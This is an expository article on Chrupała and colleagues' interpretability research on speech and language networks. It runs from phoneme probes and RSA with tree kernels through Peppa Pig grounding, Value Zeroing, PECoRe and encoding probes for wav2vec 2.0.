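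To test for meaning, the researchers used words that sound the same, such as *sale* and *sail*, which only the rest of the sentence can distinguish. A probe generally distinguished them more easily at higher layers. It failed completely on *peaking* and *peeking*, because almost every *peaking* in the captions was a misspelling of *peeking*. The similarity of sentence representations also agreed better with human ratings of meaning up to the fourth layer, but less well at the fifth, probably because this top layer had become specialised in the kind of caption found in MS COCO. On MS COCO captions, agreement with the text model kept rising through the fifth layer.

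### Phonemes inside the speech model

Phonemes are hard to find in sound because their acoustic form changes with their neighbours. The /d/ in /di/ differs physically from the /d/ in /du/, though listeners hear the same consonant. In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017), Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała looked for phonemes in the model trained on synthetic speech, which had received no information about them. The paper won the best paper award at that year's CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning.

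They first trained a probe to identify each phoneme from the network's average activity during that phoneme. The probe did best on the first two recurrent layers and much worse on the raw sound features. They then compared the representations of syllables without a probe. Given three syllables such as *be*, *me* and *my*, they tested whether the representation of *my* was closer to that of *me*, which shares its consonant, or to that of *be*, which shares nothing with it. Over 34,288 such triples, the right syllable was closer 72% of the time for the raw features, 84% for the second recurrent layer, 75% for the fifth and 67% for the utterance embedding.

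They also grouped the phonemes by how similar their representations were in the first recurrent layer. The groups largely matched linguists' classes, such as vowels, nasals and fricatives, though some rounded vowels were grouped with /b/ and /g/.

The last experiment used 25 pairs of synonyms to separate form from meaning. Alishahi and her co-authors synthesised each sentence twice, once with each synonym, and trained a probe to identify which synonym the sentence contained. The probe made few errors on any recurrent layer but many more on the utterance embedding. Much of the information about sound therefore remained in the top recurrent layer, and the attention layer removed a good part of it.

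This work used one synthetic voice, so the network's input did not include differences between speakers. Gelderloos later compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on speech to adults. According to an abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Lieke Gelderloos*, the models trained on speech to children learned faster at first, but those trained on speech to adults caught up and generalised better. The pattern also held with synthetic speech, which suggests that it came at least partly from the words and sentences rather than the tone of voice.

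### Similarity instead of labels

In October 2018 Alishahi, Chrupała and Tal Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, at the EMNLP conference. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), highlights Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman's finding that probes could predict parts of speech quite accurately from untrained recurrent networks with random weights. This complicated much of the field's work, because a probe might succeed through its own training rather than because of anything the network had learned.

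Probes also work best for predicting a label or a number, which limits their use with syntax trees. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) avoided this problem by using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that tests whether inputs that are alike in one description are also alike in another. For every pair of sentences, they computed the similarity of the two network representations and, separately, the similarity of the two syntax trees. The RSA score is the correlation between these two sets of similarities, so computing it doesn't require predicting a tree from the network.

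To compare trees they used a tree kernel, K, which counts the fragments that two trees share, and scaled it so that identical trees score 1:

K′(t₁, t₂) = K(t₁, t₂) / √(K(t₁, t₁) · K(t₂, t₂))

The tree for *the apple* has six fragments: each word with its category, the rule that joins a determiner and a noun, and that rule with either or both words filled in. The tree for *the pear* also has six, and the two trees share three, so their similarity is 3/√(6 · 6) = 0.5. For the English experiments, Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every word with a placeholder so that only structure counted, which would make these two phrases identical. The setting λ can reduce the weight of large fragments.

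They also devised a variant closer to a probe. It measures each sentence's similarity to a fixed set of 200 reference sentences, once according to the network and once according to the trees, and fits a regression to predict the tree similarities from the network similarities.

To check the methods, they trained small networks on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), whose correct structure is not in dispute. One network learned to calculate the value, one to give the depth of the tree, and one to rewrite the expression with each operator in front of its numbers. The rewriting network, whose task depended most on the structure, scored highest for similarity to the trees, at 0.53 with λ at one half. An untrained network scored −0.33. Because training started from this negative correlation, the difference between the two scores measures learning better than 0.53 alone. With an ordinary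 probe, the untrained network gave a correlation of 0.80 for tree depth, higher than the 0.70 of the network trained to calculate values.

The English test used 2,002 sentences from a treebank and two existing networks, InferSent and BERT. With large fragments at full weight, BERT's best layer had an RSA score of −0.07 before training and 0.18 after it. The regression variant gave 0.52 before training and 0.60 after it. Training clearly added syntactic information, but someone who saw only the 0.60 would have greatly overestimated how much. The scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 of BERT's 24.

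### Why untrained networks matter

Chrupała's next comparison of methods came out of a project he led at Tilburg, "Understanding visually grounded spoken language via multi-tasking". The project looked for an approach closer to the way people understand speech than that of most applications, which transcribe speech first and then analyse the text. The Netherlands eScience Center supported the project after a 2018 call for proposals, and in April 2020 it described Chrupała as an associate professor (Netherlands eScience Center, 2020). The grant also supported Bertrand Higy, who worked on the comparison with Chrupała and Alishahi.

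Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, observed that earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks, including their own from 2017, had not tested untrained versions. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each moment of sound with what came before, so its activations vary systematically with the input and a probe can learn to recognise phonemes from them. Measuring what training contributed therefore requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

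They examined three networks: a recurrent one trained on speech and images, a similar one trained to transcribe speech, and a Transformer trained to transcribe speech. A Transformer combines information from all positions in the input at once. They applied both probes and RSA to the trained and untrained versions of each network, using either the activity at a single moment (the local test) or the activity pooled over the whole utterance (the global test). In the global test, the probe predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and RSA compared the similarities between pooled representations with the similarities between phoneme strings.

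For the network that learned from images, the global tests showed a large difference between the trained and untrained versions from the first recurrent layer upwards. Averaging over time brings an untrained network's random activity close to zero, which leaves a probe little information to use. The local probe gave nearly the same results for both versions, and alone would have suggested that training taught the network little about phonemes. Local RSA gave low scores everywhere and hardly separated trained from untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues recommended always running an untrained baseline, using more than one method, and adding global tests to local ones.

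They also tested whether similarity between the images could explain the global result. Captions of similar pictures tend to share words and therefore sounds, so a network that encoded only the pictures might appear to encode phonemes. When they controlled for image similarity, the network's representations still predicted the similarity of the phoneme strings.

The 2020 study weakens one part of the 2017 work on phonemes. Without an untrained baseline, the success of the 2017 phoneme probe does not show how much the network had learned. The decline in phoneme information towards the top of that network probably did come from training, because in the untrained recurrent networks of 2020 the local probe found more phoneme information in the higher layers.

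Researchers now apply similar methods to self-supervised speech models, which learn from raw audio by predicting parts of the signal, without labels or images. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six such models on 831 hours of Dutch. Two of the six authors worked in Chrupała's department. The team measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, in every layer and at many points during training. They used RSA for acoustics and word meaning. For categories such as phonemes, they measured how well the representations formed separate clusters, because simple classification probes can miss gradual changes during training.

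Their baseline was a model of the same type trained on 900 hours of sounds other than speech. This is a stricter baseline than an untrained network because it shows what a network gains from experience with sound in general. The speech models overtook it on most measures after about 10,000 training steps. In the model the researchers followed most closely, parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and the grammatical links between words about 50,000. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that a model may need to distinguish words before it can learn how they combine. To test this, they propose suppressing information about word forms during training and checking whether syntax still emerges.

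## Tilburg since 2021: the case for spoken language, Transformer analysis and doctoral supervision

Natural language processing, which develops programs that handle human language, deals mostly with writing. In *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a short position paper, Chrupała argued that the field therefore neglects speech, the primary form of language. Children learn to speak within a few years with little or no instruction but need hundreds of hours of teaching to read and write, and many languages have no standard written form. Chrupała counts sign languages as spoken language. He describes the primacy of speech as the consensus in linguistics for at least a century, but cites a 2006 article in which P. G. Aaron and R. Malatesha Joshi argued that written language is just as natural.

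To measure the imbalance, he counted the papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of the field's publications, that had *speech*, *spoken* or *audio* in their titles. The share of such papers had stayed below 6% since 2010. The count is rough because a paper about speech may have none of these words in its title. The low share also doesn't mean that few people study speech, since speech researchers have their own conferences. Chrupała objects to this separation and also criticises speech researchers for concentrating on transcription.

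A transcript leaves out most of the intonation, rhythm and emotion of speech. Chrupała accepts that speech is harder to learn from than text because it is noisier and more variable, but he also attributes speech models' weaker results to the tests researchers use. A 2021 competition scored speech models on distinguishing phonemes, recognising words, judging grammar and matching human ratings of word similarity. A model gains little on any of these tasks by using pitch or tempo, and text models did better on the last three, often by wide margins.

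Chrupała asked text researchers to treat speech as part of their subject, and speech researchers to build systems that get from sound to meaning without going through text. This had become easier because both groups now used Transformers trained on large amounts of unlabelled data. He expected benefits for unwritten languages and for dialogue systems, which could use information that transcription loses. His strongest claim was that models that learn from written data are of "highly questionable" relevance to child language, a criticism that also applies to the models he and Alishahi had built at Saarland. He supported the claim by listing differences between speech and writing, but gave no example of a result from transcripts that failed to hold for speech.

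### Learning from *Peppa Pig*

Chrupała's earlier speech models learned from spoken captions. These are also unrealistic because they describe what is in a picture, whereas people often talk about past events, future plans and things out of sight. In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) therefore used a children's cartoon in which the characters mostly chat to each other.

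A model trained on conversation could also match sound to picture by recognising voices, without learning any words, because the character George is often the one speaking when he is on screen. The researchers avoided this problem by training on about ten hours of dialogue and testing on the narration, which has the same voice throughout and mostly describes the action.

Their model learned to match the sound and video of 2.3-second clips, much as the 2017 model had matched captions and photographs. The sound encoder was wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model trained to pick the right content for each hidden part of the signal from several alternatives. The video encoder had already learned to recognise actions from labelled videos.

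Given a piece of narration and 100 clips, the model ranked the right clip among its top ten 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A more precise test used pairs of clips whose transcripts differed in one word, such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". The table shows how often the model chose the right clip, with and without each encoder's earlier training.

| | Nouns | Verbs |
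|---|---|---|
| Both encoders pre-trained | 80% | 79% |
| Only the sound encoder pre-trained | 75% | 75% |
| Only the video encoder pre-trained | 69% | 69% |
| Neither pre-trained | 56% | 56% |

Without pre-training, the model did little better than guessing, so ten hours of cartoon dialogue were not enough on their own. The need for pre-training weakens the comparison with children, because the sound encoder had first learned from people reading aloud and the video encoder from labels that no child receives. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

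Some words were much easier than others. The model did best on words such as *ice*, *box* and *sand*, whose referents were always visible and looked much the same each time. It did worst on *house*, *car* and *cake*. The characters sometimes talk about going to somebody's house, and *cake* can mean a whole cake, a slice, dough or crumbs.

### InDeep and context mixing

Much of Chrupała's later research is part of InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"), a project funded by the Dutch Research Council and led by Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. InDeep's *PhD Students* page lists doctoral students at five Dutch universities. Chrupała, Alishahi and Zuidema supervised Hosein Mohebbi's doctorate at Tilburg. Gaofei Shen also began a doctorate with Chrupała there, and Chrupała was one of three supervisors of Gabriele Sarti, a doctoral student at the University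 of Groningen.

Mohebbi studies context mixing, the way a Transformer network combines information from other parts of the input into each position's representation. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb is *do* rather than *does* because of *pictures*. A network that has to fill in the verb therefore needs information from *pictures* at the verb's position. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every word, each of them a list of numbers. The match between the query of word i and the key of word j determines an attention weight, αᵢⱼ, and the layer adds up the values using these weights:

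zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Researchers had often used the attention weights to measure how much each word contributes. But a large weight has little effect on a small value, and later steps in the layer change zᵢ further.

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Zuidema, Chrupała and Alishahi proposed a measure called Value Zeroing. To find the contribution of word j to word i, they set vⱼ to zero, run the rest of the layer as usual, and measure how far the layer's output for word i moves:

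Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cosine(xᵢ, xᵢ with vⱼ = 0)

Here xᵢ is the output for word i. The calculation resembles the omission score of 2016, which measures the effect of deleting a word. But changing a Transformer's input also changes its attention weights, so the cause of the difference becomes unclear. Value Zeroing keeps the weights in that layer unchanged and removes only the information that word j passes on.

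The researchers tested the method on BERT, the text model from Chrupała's 2019 work, using sentences in which one word determines the answer, as *pictures* does above. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must usually have used that word. Value Zeroing gave the word more weight than other measures of context mixing did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Value Zeroing's scores also tended to be higher in layers where a probe could more easily tell singular from plural, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.10 for raw attention.

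In the last test, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much BERT's confidence in the right answer fell. Value Zeroing predicted these falls better than any other method, but the correlation was only 0.26, or 0.31 after further training on the task, so the method explains only a small part of BERT's decisions.

In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied the method to speech. French suits this purpose because its spelling marks many plurals that its pronunciation does not. *Livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so in *elle a perdu les livres* ("she lost the books") only *les* shows that the noun needs an *s*. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings of this kind that five existing models all transcribed correctly.

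Two of the models have only an encoder, which turns sound into representations that a final step converts into text. The other three are versions of Whisper, which also has a decoder that generates the transcript piece by piece, using the encoder's output and the text generated so far.

The sound of *les* contributed to the representation of the noun in the encoder-only models, mainly in the middle layers, but contributed little in Whisper's encoder. Whisper's decoder relied on the written word *les* already in the transcript.

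Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing the word *les*. Silencing it in the recording made the encoder-only models significantly less confident of the right spelling but had no significant effect on Whisper, whose confidence fell significantly when the written *les* was blanked out. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the output depends on the word. The study used only examples with a single decisive word, so it does not cover cases where several clues agree or conflict. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the EMNLP conference in December 2023.

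### Context in translation

Sarti studied how machine translation systems use context. A translator may need an earlier sentence to know whether "they" should be *ils* (masculine) or *elles* (feminine) in French, but a system can choose correctly without using that sentence. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) found that their best system chose the right pronoun in 83% of a set of film and television dialogues. It needed the context to do so in only 58% of the dialogues. In the other 25% that it got right, it could rely on biases such as a preference for the masculine.

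Their method, PECoRe, first finds the words in a translation that depend on context. The system translates a sentence with the preceding text available. The researchers then feed the same translation through the system without that text, and compare the probabilities of all possible next words at each point:

D = Σ P(y | with context) · log[P(y | with context) / P(y | without context)]

The sum runs over every possible next word y. If *elles* and *ils* have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the context, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it, D is about 1.15 using natural logarithms. D would be 0 if the context did not change the probabilities.

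For each word with a high score, PECoRe then uses feature attribution to look for the cause. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. In the version that Sarti and his co-authors preferred, an earlier word's score measures how strongly a small change to that word would affect D.

They also applied PECoRe to ordinary passages from Wikipedia. In one, a mob of market women forces a king and "Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. French uses *ils* for a man and a woman together, but the translation system wrote *elles*, and PECoRe linked the mistake to the market women. In another passage, the system turned the sports score 26-00 into 26:00, apparently because the previous sentence contained the time 10:00. A test designed around pronouns would have missed this error. However, on examples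 where people had marked the relevant context, the accuracy of PECoRe's second step varied greatly between sentences.

Sarti defended his thesis cum laude on 11 December 2025, according to InDeep's *Events* page. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026) names Arianna Bisazza, Malvina Nissim and Chrupała as his supervisors. The European Association for Machine Translation gave the thesis its Best Thesis Award for 2025 (EAMT, 2026). Sarti was the first InDeep student to complete a doctorate, so neither Mohebbi nor Shen had defended by then.

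Chrupała has also worked with Chris Emmery on rewriting texts to prevent programs from inferring private facts about the writer from the style. One of their methods, which replaces individual words, reduced such a program's accuracy to below chance, though readers could still notice some of the changes.

### Tone and the reliability of explanations

Shen's work with Chrupała concerns speech models and includes a study of tone, which Mandarin characters do not explicitly mark. The syllables *mā* ("mother") and *mǎ* ("horse") have the same consonant and vowel and differ mainly in pitch. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify Mandarin and Vietnamese tones from the representations of models for five languages. They tested the probes only on syllables whose consonants and vowels had not occurred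 together in the probes' training data, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering which tone usually goes with a syllable.

Even the models trained on English and French, which have no lexical tone, contained substantial information about Mandarin tones. Every layer of every model gave better results than pitch measurements or standard descriptions of the sound spectrum. Further training for transcription increased the information about tone in the Mandarin and Vietnamese models and reduced it in the English one, probably because English spelling doesn't require it.

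The models only partly resembled people. The English model fell furthest behind the Mandarin one on two pairs of tones that English speakers also tend to confuse. Children become sensitive to tones earlier than to consonants, but the models showed no such difference during training. Comparisons between languages are less certain, because the Vietnamese model was trained on 13,000 hours of speech and most of the others on about 1,000.

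In a second study, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether four standard feature attribution methods gave consistent answers for speech. Sound is difficult for these methods because one second contains 16,000 separate measurements, each with very little effect on the output. The researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the action, object and location in a spoken command, training it nine times per task with different random settings. The nine versions were about 99% accurate or better and nearly always agreed, so the researchers expected a reliable method to highlight the same parts of a recording for each version.

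They took the highest-scoring 20% of the input for two versions and measured the overlap. Random scores would overlap by about 20%. Even the most consistent method, Integrated Gradients, did not exceed 50% for most tasks, and averaging the scores over whole words did not help. Agreement was acceptable only when the researchers replaced whole words with silence and measured the effect on the output. This worked for the spoken commands, where particular words determine the answer, but not for speaker or gender.

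The test assumes that equally accurate models use the same evidence. Clues to a speaker's identity occur throughout a recording, so two models may use different ones, and part of the disagreement could come from the models themselves. A consistent method can also be wrong, since it can repeat the same mistake. Shen and colleagues left the question of whether the method is correct for later work.

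### The encoding probe

The probes that Chrupała had used since 2016 can show that a representation contains some information, but not how much of the representation that information accounts for. In wav2vec 2.0, for example, one probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and another identified speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, so these figures do not show that speaker identity accounts for more of the representation. Properties also overlap, so a probe for nouns and verbs may succeed by recognising individual words, since most words belong to only one category.

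Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, addressed both problems by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe, which the ACL Anthology page *Gaofei Shen* lists among the papers of EMNLP 2026, predicts the representation from the properties:

1. The researchers describe each short stretch of speech with five groups of features: acoustics, speech sounds, the speaker, the word and its syntax.
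2. They fit a regression that predicts the network's representation from all five groups together.
3. On new examples, they calculate the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the representation that the regression fails to predict.
4. They remove one group, fit the regression again, and record how much the unexplained variance rises.

Suppose the full regression leaves 0.60 of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 0.70 without the speech sounds and to 0.62 without the speaker. The speech sounds then contribute 0.10 and the speaker 0.02 beyond what the other features explain. Both numbers are on the same scale, unlike the scores of two ordinary probes.

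The speech experiments used about 230,000 examples from 100 hours of audiobooks. In the basic wav2vec 2.0 model, acoustics and speech sounds each contributed more than the speaker at every layer, although the speaker was easier to identify with an ordinary probe. The speaker contributed even less in a version trained to transcribe speech.

A version trained to identify speakers gave the opposite result. In its top four layers, the full regression explained most of the variance, but without the speaker it explained almost nothing. Removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference, yet an ordinary probe could still detect them there, so such a probe can succeed by using a very small part of a representation.

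The researchers also compared words with syntax in BERT and wav2vec 2.0. Removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even when the words remained in the regression, so overlap with particular words does not fully account for the syntactic information. But the syntactic features included word position and sentence length, so part of their contribution may have little to do with grammar.

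Words contributed more than syntax in every model, but this ranking depends partly on how many numbers describe each property. The probe used 100 numbers for a word and 25 for the acoustics. When the researchers compressed the word description to 25 numbers, it kept about 57% of its contribution in wav2vec 2.0, and with ten numbers it kept about 29%. The number of inputs does not explain the speaker's small contribution, because the speaker group had about 250 inputs, one per person. The method is also purely statistical, so it cannot show which information the network uses to produce its output. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking different features and consider comparisons of the same feature across models more reliable.
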